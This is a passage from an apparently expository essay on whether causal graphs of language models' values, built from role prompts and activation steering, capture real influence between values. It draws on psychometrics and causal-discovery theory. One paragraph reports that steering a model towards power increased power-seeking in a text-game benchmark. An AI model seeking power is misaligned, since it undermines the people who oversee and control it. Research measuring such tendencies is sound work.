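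Similarity of meaning does not fully explain why answers to different questions correlate. In Yanitski and Westbury's example, which used answers from 874,434 people to 50 personality statements, similarity of meaning correlated at only 0.46 with similarity of response. They also describe a study of psychiatric symptoms in which answers about insomnia and physical complaints were correlated even though the questions were not similarly worded, plausibly because the symptoms share bodily causes. A link between values whose questions have little in common would be much better evidence for a value graph than a link between understanding and empathy. Achievement and empathy may be such a pair. Kang and colleagues could check how far similarity of meaning explains the lines in their graph by removing near-paraphrases, or by comparing the lines with the similarity of the questions, but they report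 neither test.

### Is there a trait behind the answers?

Psychologists have long disputed what questionnaire scores measure in people. On the traditional view, a trait such as extraversion is a latent variable, a hidden quantity that causes a person's answers to all the questions about it. On the network view, there is no hidden quantity, and the things the questions cover affect each other directly. For example, insomnia causes fatigue, fatigue causes poor concentration, and "depression" is the name for the cluster. A score might also be merely a composite, like an index of social class built from income and education. Correlations cannot always show which view is right, because some latent-variable models and some network models imply exactly the same distribution of answers.

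A language model's answers come from separate runs, so one answer cannot affect another and the answers do not form a network. A value score could still measure a latent variable or be a composite of the answers. Kang and colleagues need it to measure a latent variable, because a composite of achievement answers has no effects of its own.

Factor analysis is the standard way to look for latent variables. It finds groups of questions whose answers correlate more strongly with one another than with the rest, and attributes each group to one latent variable. If a model has the traits a questionnaire was designed to measure, questions about the same trait should fall in the same group.

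Peereboom, Schwabe and Kleinberg (2024), in *Cognitive Phantoms in LLMs Through the Lens of Latent Variables*, found that language models' answers to personality questionnaires did not group into traits as people's answers did. They gave two questionnaires to 365 people and, about 400 times each, to GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo, varying only the setting that controls random word choice. People's answers to the general questionnaire, which covers six broad traits, grouped roughly as the theory predicts. GPT-4 Turbo gave the same answer to some statements every time, which made the analysis impossible. The other two models' answers to the second questionnaire, on dark traits such as sadism, did not share enough variation to justify looking for underlying factors.

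On the general questionnaire, a test of the expected structure produced impossible correlations between factors (above 1) for GPT-3.5's answers and reached no solution for GPT-4's. A search that did not assume this structure found factors, but in both models the first consisted almost entirely of reverse-scored statements, where agreement counts against the trait, so the answers had grouped more by the form of the statement than by its topic.

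Average scores did not reveal this problem in GPT-4. Its honesty score correlated negatively with its scores on the dark traits (between −0.22 and −0.24), so a researcher who looked only at those numbers would have concluded that the questionnaires worked. A value graph also starts from averages, so it could look sensible despite having the same problem.

*Cognitive Phantoms* is now mainly of historical interest. It tested early GPT models on personality, not values, and put all 102 statements in one prompt. Its design also had little chance of revealing traits. Peereboom and colleagues assumed that a model resembles a population but acknowledge that it may instead resemble an individual, and testing one person 400 times would not show how extraversion varies between people.

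Role prompts supply the missing variation, and Petrov and colleagues used them and asked each question in a separate run. Their results depended on the kind of role. With 150 short, generic character descriptions, GPT-4 answered consistently within all 13 scales, but its Big Five traits correlated with one another much more strongly than they do in people. With 1,000 roles built mostly from the demographic details of real people, only four of the 13 scales reached the usual threshold for consistency. Kang and colleagues' roles fall between these two kinds, since they combine demographic details with a personality type. They found that about four in five of the answers that changed within a value moved the same way, which is the closest they come to testing for a latent variable. This suggests a common influence on those answers, but it does not show that each value has a state of its own.

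Recent work on many more models gives the defender a better reply. In *Do LLMs Have Values?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) put 150,000 queries to each of 106 models and placed the results in the same ten-dimensional Schwartz space as survey data from about 95,000 people. Individual answers fluctuated, but advanced models clustered tightly around a stable centre, and most were further from their closest country than any two countries are from each other. They define a model's values as the latent, stable preference structure behind its judgments, and also find that its answers depend on the prompt and on any reasoning it does first.

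The scores seem to reflect something durable about a model, but their stability doesn't show how the ten dimensions affect one another. A model could lean towards stimulation and away from tradition because training rewarded each tendency separately.

### Default values and prompted values

If the internal states exist, they may differ depending on how researchers elicit them. In *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression*, Han, Lim and colleagues (2026) compared the values a model expresses by default, which they call intrinsic, with those it expresses when instructed. They collected 26,334 opening messages from real chatbot conversations and generated two sets of responses, one with an empty system prompt and one with a system prompt telling the model to hold a certain value. They then used GPT-4o-mini to sort the responses by whether they expressed the value.

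For each of Schwartz's ten values and each condition, Han and colleagues averaged the activations over the responses that expressed the value and subtracted the average over those that did not. This gave two steering vectors per value, an intrinsic one and a prompted one. The two pointed in partly similar directions. To see what was distinctive about each, they removed the part that lay along the other. If u is the intrinsic vector and w the prompted one, the distinctive part of u is

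u − (⟨u, w⟩ / ⟨w, w⟩) · w,

where ⟨u, w⟩ is the dot product. They then steered Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, with each vector and gave it a Schwartz questionnaire in English, Chinese, Spanish, French and Korean.

| Vector added to the activations | Average rise in the target value, six-point questionnaire | Average rise, free-form answers scored from 0 to 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Intrinsic | 1.74 | 0.98 |
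| Prompted | 2.21 | 1.04 |
| Intrinsic, with the prompted part removed | 0.47 | 0.48 |
| Prompted, with the intrinsic part removed | 1.62 | 0.52 |

On the six-point questionnaire, the prompted vector kept most of its effect without the part it shared with the intrinsic vector, so prompting evidently adds something that the intrinsic vector lacks. Part of what it adds is the same for every value. When Han and colleagues subtracted each value's intrinsic vector from its prompted one, the ten differences pointed in similar directions, with an average cosine similarity of 0.476. They interpret the common direction as a general tendency to follow instructions.

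This is a problem for a graph built from role prompts. Of Kang and colleagues' 2,525 rows, only the 25 with the empty role show the model without a character, and even those come from edited activations. The graph may therefore describe how the model adjusts its answers to suit a character. Its default values could be connected differently, which would matter to an engineer who wants to change them. The evidence is indirect, though, because Han and colleagues' prompts named a value and told the model to hold it, whereas Kang and colleagues' roles do not state which values to hold. Nobody has compared graphs from the two conditions.

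Han and colleagues also provide the strongest reply to the sceptic, because their vectors are candidates for the internal states that the separate-prompts argument requires. Vectors extracted from English conversations raised scores for the target values in four other languages, in both multiple-choice and free-form answers. Outside questionnaires, steering towards power increased power-seeking in a benchmark built from text games, and steering towards benevolence reduced it. Since adding a vector has consistent effects across these settings, the scores are not just an artefact of the questions.

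The shared part of the intrinsic and prompted vectors also reflects relations between values. When Han and colleagues projected the ten shared directions onto a plane, the values formed clusters that matched Schwartz's four broader groups, with an R² of about 0.6 to 0.7. The directions that distinguish intrinsic from prompted expression showed no such pattern.

These results rebut the claim that value scores measure nothing inside the model, but they provide much less support for the claim that one value causes another. Each steering test shows that a vector can raise the value it targets. Even if a vector changed two values, it might change both directly rather than change one through the other, and it would not be the only vector that works. We would also expect the circular layout from any system that represents the meanings of the words, since Pellert and colleagues recovered much of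 it from the questionnaire's text alone.

### Priorities instead of influence

Values can be related without influencing one another. Someone who misses a friend's birthday to work late has put achievement before friendship, but may still care about the friend as much as before. *Constitutional Value Potentials* (Che and Wu, 2026) models this kind of relation in language models' activations. In one example, a user asks for help knocking down a wasp nest. A full answer serves helpfulness, while a cautious one serves harmlessness. A judge model scores how well the response preserves each value from 0 to 100, and the difference between the two scores shows which value the response put first.

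Their method gives each value a number, its loading, and predicts the outcome of a conflict from the difference between two loadings. In the simplest version, the model's activations for a request and response reduce to a single coordinate z, and the predicted margin between values i and j is

m(i, j) = (λᵢ − λⱼ) · z.

Suppose the loadings are 0.5 for harmlessness, 0.2 for privacy and −0.7 for helpfulness, and z is 10. Harmlessness then outscores privacy by 3, privacy outscores helpfulness by 9, and harmlessness outscores helpfulness by 12, the sum of the other two margins. If another request gives z = −10, every margin reverses, so the order of priority depends on the request even though the loadings are fixed.

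Because the margins add up in this way, Che and Wu could predict a conflict between two values without any labelled examples of it. Across five models, these predictions scored between 0.69 and 0.81 on average, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. They were most accurate for conflicts with helpfulness or autonomy, and less accurate for conflicts between protective values such as privacy and fairness. In Qwen2.5-7B, steering along the predicted directions shifted the outcome as intended for all eight pairs tested, by an average of 42.8 points on the judge's scale. Directions fitted to each pair's own examples shifted it by 59.0 points, and random directions by 3.2.

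Some predictions failed. With few other conflicts to learn from, the method placed honesty and fairness on the wrong side of privacy. Meanings overlap here too, as Che and Wu acknowledge of honesty and transparency, two of their ten values. They do not claim to have found the mechanism the model uses to settle conflicts, which they say would require further causal tests.

Even so, their results offer another explanation for side effects. In 86% of comparisons, a steering direction fitted to one pair of values moved the outcome for a different pair by more than 10 points. If many conflicts depend on one coordinate, an edit that shifts it will change many trade-offs at once, even if no value affects another.

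If achievement and empathy only compete for priority, steering a model towards achievement should lower its empathy score only on questions where it has to choose between them. If achievement acts on empathy, the score should also fall on questions where only empathy is at stake. Most *ValueBench* questions, such as "Should I hang around doing nothing?", do not ask the model to choose between two named values, so competition alone is unlikely to explain all the side effects that Kang and colleagues recorded. But they did not sort their questions by whether a second value was at stake, so it is not possible to tell from their results how much of each side effect came from competition.

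## The case for using steering as an experiment

The sceptic wants evidence of internal states that act on one another, which scores alone cannot provide. Proponents of the third view try to get that evidence by experiment. If a model has an internal state behind its achievement score, a researcher can change that state, ask the questions again and see whether the empathy score changes. Support for this view comes mainly from theorems about experiments, many of them older than today's language models, and from a practical advantage that psychologists lack.

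A language model carries nothing over from one run to the next. With random word choice switched off, a researcher can run it twice on the same question in the same role, with and without a steering edit, and the edit is the only difference between the runs. Psychologists cannot return a person to the state they were in before they answered a questionnaire, so they usually compare people who received a treatment with others who did not.

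Comparing each role with itself, with and without steering, can make the estimate much more precise because it removes the differences between roles. Suppose an edit lowers empathy by 0.3 of a standard deviation. A comparison of 100 steered roles with 100 different unsteered ones has a standard error of √(2/100), or about 0.14, so the effect is only about twice the standard error. If the edit had the same effect in every role, comparing a single role with itself would be enough to detect it.

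### Setting a value and shifting it

Eberhardt and Scheines (2007), in *Interventions and Causal Inference*, distinguish structural interventions, which set a variable and remove the influence of its usual causes, from parametric interventions, which shift the variable without removing that influence. Other authors call these hard (or perfect) and soft interventions. A drug trial is structural if a coin flip determines who takes the drug, because a patient's age then no longer affects whether they take it. Giving every subject an extra $10,000 a year is a parametric intervention on income, which still depends on education and family background.

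Shifting may be the only way to intervene on people's mental states. Eberhardt and Scheines cite an argument by the philosopher John Campbell that nobody can make a person's belief independent of their earlier beliefs and experiences. If someone did, we might doubt that the result was still the same person.

A language model allows both. Let v be a steering vector of length 1. The product v·h then measures how far the activations h lie along it. Adding α times the vector gives

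v·(h + αv) = v·h + α,

so the new position still depends on the old one. Suppose the position is −2 for a hospice nurse and 1 for a sales director, and α is 3. Steering moves them to 1 and 4, and they remain 3 apart. To set the position, the researcher would replace h with h + (c − v·h)v, which puts both roles at exactly c.

Adding a steering vector is therefore a shift. Kang and colleagues' edits, which multiplied an SAE feature by 100, are also shifts. A feature at 0.1 goes to 10 and a feature at 0.3 goes to 30, so whatever made the two values differ still makes them differ.

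### Separating the chain from the fork

A shift is enough to distinguish structures that observation alone cannot. The table uses the same three structures connecting achievement and empathy through power, with the same invented numbers and linear effects as before. It assumes that each edit directly changes only one value, which may not be true of real edits.

| Structure | Correlation of achievement and empathy, no steering | The same, with achievement steered up by 1 in every run | Change in empathy when achievement is steered up by 1 | Change in achievement when power is steered up by 1 | Change in empathy when power is steered up by 1 |
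|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain: achievement → power → empathy | −0.30 | −0.30 | −0.30 | 0 | −0.50 |
| Reversed chain: empathy → power → achievement | −0.30 | −0.30 | 0 | 0.60 | 0 |
| Fork: achievement ← power → empathy | −0.30 | −0.30 | 0 | 0.60 | −0.50 |

We can tell the structures apart by how the values change from unsteered to steered runs. The correlation among steered runs doesn't help, because a shift leaves every causal arrow in place. Steering achievement separates the chain from the fork, but steering power separates all three structures, because each produces a different pair of changes.

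If the researcher set achievement to random values instead, the correlation would stay at −0.30 under the chain but fall to zero under the fork and the reversed chain.

### How many experiments 17 values need

Eberhardt, Glymour and Scheines (2012), in *On the Number of Experiments Sufficient and in the Worst Case Necessary*, worked out how many experiments are enough to identify any acyclic graph on N variables when each experiment sets its targets at random. If each experiment can randomise only one variable, N − 1 experiments are enough. If each can randomise any number of variables independently, the number is log₂ N, rounded down, plus 1. The hardest graphs need the full number in each case. Kang and colleagues' 17 values would therefore need at most 16 experiments in the first case and 5 in the second.

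The smaller number is possible because one experiment can test many pairs. If an experiment randomises achievement but not empathy, and the two remain associated whatever other values the researcher holds constant, an arrow runs from achievement to empathy. Otherwise, the arrow might run the other way or be absent. A second experiment can distinguish these two possibilities, either by randomising empathy but not achievement or by leaving both untouched and checking whether they are connected. Randomising both doesn't show how they are related.

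One way to fit all 136 pairs into five experiments is to number the values from 0 to 16 in binary, from 00000 to 10000. Each experiment corresponds to one digit and randomises the values with a 1 in that position. Any two numbers differ in at least one digit, so at least one experiment randomises one value of the pair but not the other. No value has the number 11111, so another experiment always provides the second test. For example, if achievement is 00001 and empathy is 00010, one experiment randomises only achievement, another only empathy, and the other three neither.

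Shifting variables can require even fewer experiments than setting them. Eberhardt and Scheines show that N − 1 experiments are again necessary in the worst case if each experiment shifts a single variable, but that one experiment is enough if it shifts many variables independently. For 17 values, a researcher would prepare edits for 16 of them and, in every run, flip a separate coin for each edit to decide whether to apply it. Settings interfere with one another because each removes the arrows into the variable it sets, whereas shifts leave the whole graph in place.

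The coin flips can show which of two connected values acts on the other. Suppose achievement and empathy are directly connected. If achievement acts on empathy, the coin flip for the achievement edit is associated with the empathy score. If the effect runs the other way, achievement is a collider, because the coin flip and empathy both act on it, and the two are associated only among runs with the same achievement score.

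All these results depend on faithfulness, acyclicity and causal sufficiency. They also require the researcher to know exactly which variables are independent in each experiment, so they don't show how many roles or questions to use. Eberhardt and Scheines warn that the single experiment with many shifts needs more data because its tests must hold more variables constant.

### When only some values have a good edit

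A researcher who has usable edits for only three or four of the values can still identify the graph up to an equivalence class, usually a smaller one than observation gives. For interventions that set variables, *Characterization and Greedy Learning of Interventional Markov Equivalence Classes* (Hauser and Bühlmann, 2011) gives a simple test of whether two graphs belong to the same class. The researcher draws each graph once per experiment, leaving out the arrows into the variables that the experiment set. If the two graphs connect the same pairs of variables and have the same colliders in every drawing, the researcher cannot distinguish them with those experiments.

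The test requires that each variable be left alone in at least one experiment. If every run sets achievement, the data cannot show whether empathy normally affects it, because setting achievement removes the arrow from empathy to achievement. Including unedited runs always satisfies the condition.

Yang, Katcoff and Uhler (2018), in *Characterizing and Learning Equivalence Classes of Causal DAGs under Interventions*, extended the result to shifts. If the data include unedited runs, shifting a set of variables identifies the same class as setting them. A researcher who can only nudge a value by steering can therefore, in principle, learn as much about the causal structure as one who can set it.

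Without unedited runs, the equality can fail. Suppose achievement acts on empathy, and a researcher has one batch of runs with achievement edited and another with empathy edited. If the edits set the values directly, the two batches reveal which value acts on the other. If the edits only change how each value responds to its causes, a causal model in which empathy acts on achievement can reproduce both batches exactly. That model implies different unedited behaviour, but the researcher has no unedited runs to check it against.

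### What randomised steering secures despite hidden causes

A steering vector does not remove the influence of a role description that affects both achievement and empathy. But if a coin flip decides whether to apply the vector, we can still reliably answer the narrower question of how applying it changes the scores, because the coin flip and the scores have no common cause.

Suppose the roles differ in an unmeasured trait, caring. Each standard deviation of caring lowers achievement by 0.6 and raises empathy by 0.5, and achievement has no effect on empathy. The two scores still correlate at −0.30. If we then steer achievement up by 1 in a random half of the runs, the correlation remains −0.30 within each half, but average empathy is the same in both, which correctly indicates that achievement has no effect on empathy. If achievement also lowered empathy by 0.2 per unit, average empathy would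 be 0.2 lower in the steered half, and caring would not bias the comparison.

*Joint Causal Inference from Multiple Contexts* (Mooij, Magliacane and Claassen, 2016) proves a general version. If the outcome cannot affect the assignment, the two share no hidden cause, and nobody has selected the data based on the results, then any association between assignment and outcome is causal, and the difference between the groups is the effect of the assignment.

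This is the total effect of the edit on empathy, by every route. It can be treated as the effect of achievement only if the edit affects empathy solely through achievement. Economists make the same assumption when they use an instrumental variable, which is an outside influence on a cause that affects the outcome only through that cause. Eberhardt and Scheines note the similarity.

Separating direct from indirect effects is harder. Eberhardt and Scheines give an example with three variables and a hidden common cause behind each pair. Even with experiments that shift all three variables, independence tests cannot show whether one variable affects another directly as well as through the third. Linearity would help, because the indirect effect could then be subtracted from the total. In the chain, achievement has a total effect of −0.30 on empathy. It raises power by 0.6, and power has an effect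 of −0.5 on empathy, so the route through power accounts for 0.6 × (−0.5) = −0.30, which leaves no direct effect. This calculation requires a clean edit for power as well as one for achievement.

### Treating the SAE edits as known conditions

Kang and colleagues had most of what such an analysis needs. Their 2,525 rows pair each of the 25 feature edits with the same 101 roles, which balances the differences between roles at least as well as random assignment would. But they gave the PC algorithm the scores without labels for the edits, and so treated the effects of the edits as natural variation.

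Dropping the labels can create lines in the graph. Suppose achievement and empathy are unrelated among rows with the same edit, but one of the 25 features raises both by 1.5 standard deviations. In the pooled table, the two scores correlate at about 0.08, which is enough for the algorithm to connect them.

Mooij and colleagues offer a way to keep the labels. The researcher adds columns that record the conditions behind each row, pools all the rows, and runs a causal discovery algorithm that accepts background knowledge. The most useful background knowledge is that the scores did not cause the conditions. If the assignment was random or balanced, the researcher can add that no hidden cause affects both the conditions and the scores. The framework can also allow for hidden causes shared by the scores, if the researcher replaces the PC algorithm with one that allows for them.

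The researcher does not need to know which value an edit targets, because the algorithm can infer the target from the data. Suppose feature 1312 is associated with both achievement and empathy, but among rows with the same achievement score, it is not associated with empathy. The graph would then show an arrow from the feature to achievement and another from achievement to empathy. If the feature were still associated with empathy among those rows, the edit might also affect empathy without going through achievement, or achievement and empathy might share a hidden cause.

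Kang and colleagues could reanalyse their table in this way by adding a column for each feature and columns for the job, gender and personality type of each role. It would also help to run each of the 101 roles once without an edit, because the 2,525 rows include no unedited runs and so lack the baseline that Yang and colleagues' result requires. This would enlarge the table by only 4%. The questions were sampled at random, so two rows for the same role differ in their questions as well as their edits. Asking the same questions in both would allow a proper comparison of the same role under different edits.

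A new experiment could estimate each edit's effect more precisely by switching the 25 edits on and off independently. In 2,525 rows, each edit would be on about 1,260 times, compared with 101 in the existing design. Ignoring any gain from comparing each role with itself, the standard error of an edit's effect would fall from about 0.14 to 0.04 standard deviations. This assumes that the effects of different edits add together. The model would also have to remain coherent with about a dozen edits on at once, which probably rules out multiplying features by 100.

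A column should record what the researchers did, not what they hoped to do. Mooij and colleagues describe an experiment in which a coin flip decides which plants receive sugar water and which receive nothing. An analyst who records only the sugar will credit it with growth that the water caused. An analyst who labels a column "achievement" when the edit multiplied feature 1312 could make the same mistake.

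### When the values themselves have to be found

So far, a score has represented each value. But nobody knows in advance which directions in activation space hold the internal states that the sceptic asks for. Causal representation learning tries to recover hidden variables, and the graph that connects them, from measurements that mix those variables.

Squires, Seigal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Causal Disentanglement via Interventions*, study the simplest case, in which the hidden variables affect one another linearly, the measurements are a fixed linear mixture of them, and each experiment changes one hidden variable. They prove that unedited data and one setting intervention on each hidden variable are enough to identify the graph, and that in the worst case all of these are necessary. For 17 values, that means 17 edits plus the unedited runs. Shifts identify only which variables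 are upstream of which, so an engineer would learn which values an edit might affect, but not which arrows carry the effect.

Their example with two hidden variables shows why every variable needs an edit. Call the variables achievement and empathy, and suppose there are two measured activations. Raising empathy by 1 changes the activations by (−2, 2). Raising achievement by 1 changes them by (2, −1) directly and also lowers empathy by 1, so the total change is

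(2, −1) − (−2, 2) = (4, −3).

A rival model has no arrow between the two and gives achievement the direction (4, −3). Both models imply the same covariances, in unedited data and in data where an intervention has changed the variance of achievement.

This is the engineer's original problem in geometric form. No amount of data from these two conditions can settle it, but setting empathy at random would, because the intervention cuts the arrow. The activations that accompany a rise in achievement then change from (4, −3) to (2, −1) in the first model and stay at (4, −3) in the second.

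Ordinary steering fits this theorem badly because the theorem's method compares covariances, and adding the same vector in every run changes the averages but not the covariances. Varying the strength at random would not help, because Squires and colleagues exclude shifts that change a variable's variance without changing how it depends on its causes. Multiplying an SAE feature changes that dependence, so edits like those of Kang and colleagues would qualify if each feature were one of the hidden variables.

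Activations may not be a linear mixture of values. *Nonparametric Identifiability of Causal Representations from Unknown Interventions* (2023) addresses the general problem, where the equations have no assumed form and the targets are unknown. *Linear Causal Representation Learning by Topological Ordering, Pruning, and Disentanglement* (Chen, Liu and Wang, 2026) cites a result by Varıcı and colleagues for nonlinear mixtures that uses two different setting interventions per variable as well as unedited data. That would be 35 datasets for 17 values.

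Chen and colleagues' own method, CREATOR, uses data from several environments and does not need interventions on single variables. The graph must stay the same across environments, but the strengths of the effects must vary enough, and there must be at least as many environments as hidden variables. The effects and the mixture must be linear, and at most one of the independent random influences on the variables may follow a normal distribution. CREATOR searches for a combination of measurements that is independent of what is left after its contribution is removed. Only a variable with no causes passes this test in every environment. The method removes that variable's influence, repeats the search to put the variables in causal order, and then deletes the arrows that the data do not support.

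Even under these assumptions, CREATOR recovers the graph but not always the separate variables. It may return a variable mixed with one of its parents if that parent also acts on all of the variable's children. This condition always holds for a variable with no children. Empathy has no children in the chain from achievement through power to empathy, so the recovered "empathy" could be a blend of empathy and power.

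Chen and colleagues tried CREATOR on six language models, including Llama 3.1 Instruct and BLOOM. For the environments, they used stories that GPT-4 and DeepSeek wrote in three styles (news, fairy tale and plain text). They treated each story's background, condition and ending as the hidden variables and the models' last hidden states as the measurements. By common sense, the background should affect the condition and the ending, and the condition should affect the ending, which gives three arrows per model. CREATOR found 15 of the 18 arrows across the six models, including all three in three of the models, while an earlier method, LiNGCReL, found 8.

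Chen and colleagues call the study a proof of concept. It was an easy test because the expected graph connects every pair of variables, so it could not show whether CREATOR draws arrows where none belong. They also had to work out which recovered variable was the background and which was the ending, by checking how well keywords from the stories predicted each one. The environments were styles of text and nobody edited the models, so the graph may describe how stories are organised more than how a model computes. Applying the method to 17 values would require at least 17 environments in which the values influence one another with different strengths.

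## Do value scores share causes that the graph leaves out?

The PC algorithm's results depend on causal sufficiency, the assumption that no common cause of two values is missing from the graph. A missing common cause can distort the results only if it varies from row to row. Every row in the Gemma table comes from the same trained model, so training, the cause most often suspected, cannot make two scores rise and fall together, even if it made the model both considerate and hard-working.

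Training and habits of response, such as a readiness to agree, matter as common causes when each row is a different model. Within a single model, the possible common causes are whatever the researchers changed between runs. For Kang and colleagues, these are the role prompt, the activation edit and the random choice of questions. The role prompt and the edit are more serious than the choice of questions, which mostly adds noise because each question counts towards only one value.

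### The role and the edit are both missing

All 17 scores in a row share a role and an edit, but neither is a node in the graph. In Gemma, a role changes 14.6 of the 17 values on average, and a role that changes that many changes both values in about 14.6 × 13.6 / 2 = 99 of the 136 pairs. An edit changes 4.3 values on average, which corresponds to about 7 pairs. For Llama, the figures are about 26 pairs for a role and 7 for an edit, so roles are the bigger concern in both models.

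The omission would be harmless if each role directly changed only one value and that change caused the others. The counts include indirect changes, so they can't show whether this is the case, but Kang and colleagues believe that roles and edits directly affect several values. If so, the algorithm may connect values that have no influence on one another.

A personality type could have the same effect as an edit that raises two unrelated scores. The third letter of a Myers-Briggs type is T for people who decide by thinking and F for people who decide by feeling. In an invented example, half the roles are F and score 0.8 standard deviations higher on empathy and 0.6 lower on achievement than the T roles. Even if the two scores are otherwise unrelated, they correlate at about −0.11 across the whole table, which is enough for the algorithm to connect them.

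### Seventeen scores with one hidden cause

An extreme case shows how badly the algorithm can go wrong. Suppose one hidden factor affects all 17 scores and none of the scores affects another, so the true value graph has no arrows. Each score is 0.7 times the factor plus independent noise, and the factor and scores all have a standard deviation of 1. Any two scores then have a correlation of 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49.

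To remove a line, the algorithm has to find other scores that make the correlation disappear when it holds them constant. Holding the factor constant would work, but the factor is not in the table, and the other scores are imperfect substitutes for it. If every pair correlates at r, holding one other score constant leaves a correlation of

(r − r²) / (1 − r²) = r / (1 + r).

The remaining scores again all correlate equally, so we can repeat the step. Holding two scores constant leaves a correlation of r / (1 + 2r), and holding k constant leaves r / (1 + kr), which shrinks as k grows but never reaches zero. The table shows the expected test statistic for 2,525 independent rows and for 101, the number of different roles. The test rejects independence when the statistic exceeds 1.96.

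| Other scores held constant | Remaining correlation | Test statistic, 2,525 rows | Test statistic, 101 rows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.49 | 26.9 | 5.3 |
| 1 | 0.33 | 17.2 | 3.4 |
| 4 | 0.17 | 8.4 | 1.6 |
| 15 | 0.059 | 2.9 | 0.5 |

With 2,525 independent rows, even the last test is typically significant, so the algorithm would keep all 136 lines except some lost by chance. The result does not depend much on the value of 0.7. With 0.5, the last statistic is still 2.6.

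With less information, the algorithm's output looks more like a discovery, because wrongly deleted lines can create arrows. Kang and colleagues' rows are not independent, because each role appears 25 times, so their table carries less information than 2,525 separate roles would. With 101 rows, one per role, the typical test no longer detects a connection once the algorithm holds four scores constant, and the algorithm starts to delete lines more or less at random. Suppose it deletes the line between achievement and empathy when power is not among the scores held constant, and both are still connected to power. The algorithm then draws arrows from achievement and empathy to power, although in this example only the hidden factor affects any of the scores.

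A sparse drawing would not rule out shared causes that the graph omits, because Kang and colleagues removed every arrow that a longer path already implied. If arrows connected every pair of the 17 values, with no loops, that step would leave a single chain of 16 arrows.

A hidden factor might also explain some of the graphs' success with new roles. If some values depend on the factor more than others, the algorithm is more likely to keep the lines between those values, which also tend to change together when a new role shifts the factor. Such a graph could predict the side effects of role prompts fairly well, but it would fail to predict those of an edit that changed achievement without changing the factor, which is the kind of edit the engineer wants.

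### Evidence for shared factors

Comparisons between models do show one dominant factor. *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses* covers 50 models and 45 questionnaires, including a Schwartz values survey, with each question sent in a separate request. Each model received one score per questionnaire. The weighted combination of scores that captured the most variation, called the first component, accounted for 47.1% of the variance, and the second component accounted for 12.0%. Of the 45 questionnaire scores, 32 had a correlation with the first component above 0.5 or below -0.5.

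The component seems partly to reflect how readily a model attributes experiences to itself. When the researchers told the models to answer as a typical human, the models disagreed less with one another. A score that gave the most weight to the questions where disagreement fell the most had a correlation of 0.86 with the component. Three psychology students also rated 289 of the questions on six properties. Models that agreed with questions about inner life tended to be higher on the component, while models that agreed with questions where a yes makes a good impression tended to be lower. But the six properties together explained only 22.1% of the variation in how questions correlated with the component, so this interpretation is incomplete.

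Anyone who builds a value graph with one row per model must account for this component. Even GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4-Pro scored far apart on it, at 1.42 and −10.34. Whether it affects the graphs for Gemma and Llama is less clear, because the study compares models rather than roles within a model. Roles might shift a single model in the same way, for instance by making it answer as a person. But all of Kang and colleagues' roles except the empty one describe a person, so only 25 of their 2,525 rows lack such a description.

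Different versions of the same model also provide evidence. In *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026) tried to raise 24 traits, such as power-seeking and cooperation, one at a time in three open models. They used instructions, examples in the prompt and two kinds of training, and they first removed test questions that also measured other traits. Three clusters of traits accounted for about half of the variance in the results. The models also changed in characteristic ways whichever trait was the target, which the researchers call drift. In Qwen3.5-9B, drift moved the model back towards its base version, from before it was trained as an assistant.

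Drift is the kind of common cause a value graph would leave out. If each row were a differently trained version of the model, traits sensitive to drift would rise and fall together without influencing one another. The clusters are weaker evidence of a common cause, since traits that influence one another could also form clusters.

The closest evidence on role prompts comes from activations. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) had three open models answer 240 questions in 275 roles and averaged the activations for each role. The main direction of variation ran from characters such as a ghost or a bard to roles such as a reviewer or a consultant, with the model's default assistant character near the latter end. The roles' positions along this direction correlated above 0.92 across the three models. Steering activations away from the assistant end made the models more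 likely to take on other identities, so the direction affects behaviour.

This direction is a plausible hidden cause of many value scores, but one factor would not be enough. Lu and colleagues needed between 4 and 19 components, depending on the model, to account for 70% of the variance between roles. Kang and colleagues' roles probably vary less along the main direction, since they are all people with jobs rather than characters such as ghosts. Lu and colleagues also measured activations rather than value scores, so their results do not show how much of the correlation between value scores comes from this direction.

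A tendency to say yes could also make value scores correlate. Suppose a role makes the model switch 10% of its answers from no to yes, and yes counts in favour of the value on 80% of the questions. On Kang and colleagues' scale from −1 to +1, the score rises by 0.1 × 2 × (0.8 − 0.2) = 0.12, and so does the score for every other value with the same mix of questions. The effect cancels only if yes and no count in favour of the value equally often. The concern is realistic because Peereboom and colleagues found that early GPT models' answers grouped more by the form of the statement than by its topic.

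### Holding the known causes constant

Comparing only rows with the same role and the same edit would remove the shared causes, but it would also remove every line from the graph. Suppose Kang and colleagues repeated each of their 2,525 combinations of role and edit a hundred times, with a fresh selection of questions each time. Within one combination, any two value scores, such as achievement and empathy, would be unrelated, because the model answers every question in a separate run and everything the runs share would be held constant.

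Fixing the role and the edit also fixes both leanings, so no variation is left that could show one acting on the other, even if the model did derive its leaning towards empathy from its leaning towards achievement. Researchers can hold some parts of a role constant, such as the gender and the personality type, while varying the job. This rules out the constant parts as common causes, but not any common causes that come with the job.

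A better approach is to add the known causes to the data as columns, which can also expose hidden ones. As with feature 1312, the test is whether the edit is still associated with empathy among rows with the same achievement score. Mooij and colleagues give the example of a ban on violent computer games. Suppose a genetic predisposition makes some children both play more and behave more aggressively. A child who plays for many hours despite the ban is more likely to have the predisposition, so the ban will be associated with aggression even among children who play for the same number of hours. This test is harder to use with steering edits, because an edit that changes four values may well affect empathy without going through achievement.

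### Allowing for hidden causes in the graph

Researchers who cannot list all the common causes can use Fast Causal Inference (FCI), which also starts from tests of conditional independence but allows for hidden common causes. It produces a partial ancestral graph, in which a small circle at the end of a line means the data do not determine whether an arrowhead belongs there.

In the earlier example with four values, achievement and empathy each affect power, and power affects social cynicism. The PC algorithm recovers all three arrows, but FCI recovers only the one from power to social cynicism. FCI puts an arrowhead at power and a circle at achievement on the line between them, which means that power does not cause achievement, but that achievement may cause power or the two may share a hidden cause. The line between empathy and power gets the same marks. FCI can recover the arrow from power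 to social cynicism for the same reason as in the example of the ban. A hidden cause of power and social cynicism would have made achievement and social cynicism related among cases with the same power score, and they are unrelated.

In the example with one hidden factor, FCI would connect all 17 values and put a circle at both ends of every line. The result is correct but useless to the engineer, because each line means only that either value might influence the other or that a hidden cause might affect both.

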